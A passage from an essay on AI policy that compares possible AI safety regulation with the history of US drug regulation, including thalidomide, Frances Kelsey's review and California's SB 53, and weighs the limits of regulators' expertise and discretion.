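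The 1962 drug law required evidence from "adequate and well-controlled" studies without fixing every detail, and the FDA came to insist on randomised trials as it worked out what that meant. An AI law could similarly set a general standard and let experts update the tests. But discretion can also help those who want weaker rules. The 2018 bank law let the Federal Reserve keep strict requirements for banks the size of Silicon Valley Bank, but the Fed chose to relax many of them.

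Nobody can point to a past AI catastrophe, whereas Campbell could also list people whom untested drugs had killed or blinded. Waiting for disasters was a terrible way to improve drug law, but it was possible because each disaster was limited. The worst AI catastrophe might leave no government to learn from it.

Thalidomide is the more hopeful precedent, since Congress acted mainly in response to harm in other countries and a narrow escape at home. The Hugging Face attack was also a narrow escape, but newspapers had no injured children to photograph, as they did with thalidomide. The absence of victims may also make AI rules harder to defend later, because nobody can identify the people a successful rule saved, whereas patients and their families can testify about how weak drug rules harmed them.

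Finally, AI companies hold most of the relevant expertise. A few simple animal experiments or a look through the medical journals would have exposed the poison in 1937, but testing a frontier model requires scarce specialists, large amounts of computing power and access that the developer controls.

Drug regulators reduced a similar disadvantage by making companies prove that their drugs were safe. Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept thalidomide off the US market by judging the company's evidence inadequate, without having to discover what the drug did to a foetus. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, an official who finds a developer's safety framework unconvincing cannot block the model's release.

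Scientists already broadly agreed on what counted as good evidence about a drug when Kelsey did her work. Even a stricter law would not give AI officials that advantage because, as Britain's testers warned Burnham, there is still no reliable proof that safety methods will work for more powerful AI systems. If officials demanded such proof now, they might have to block every new frontier model, and if they accepted less, they would have to decide how much risk to allow.
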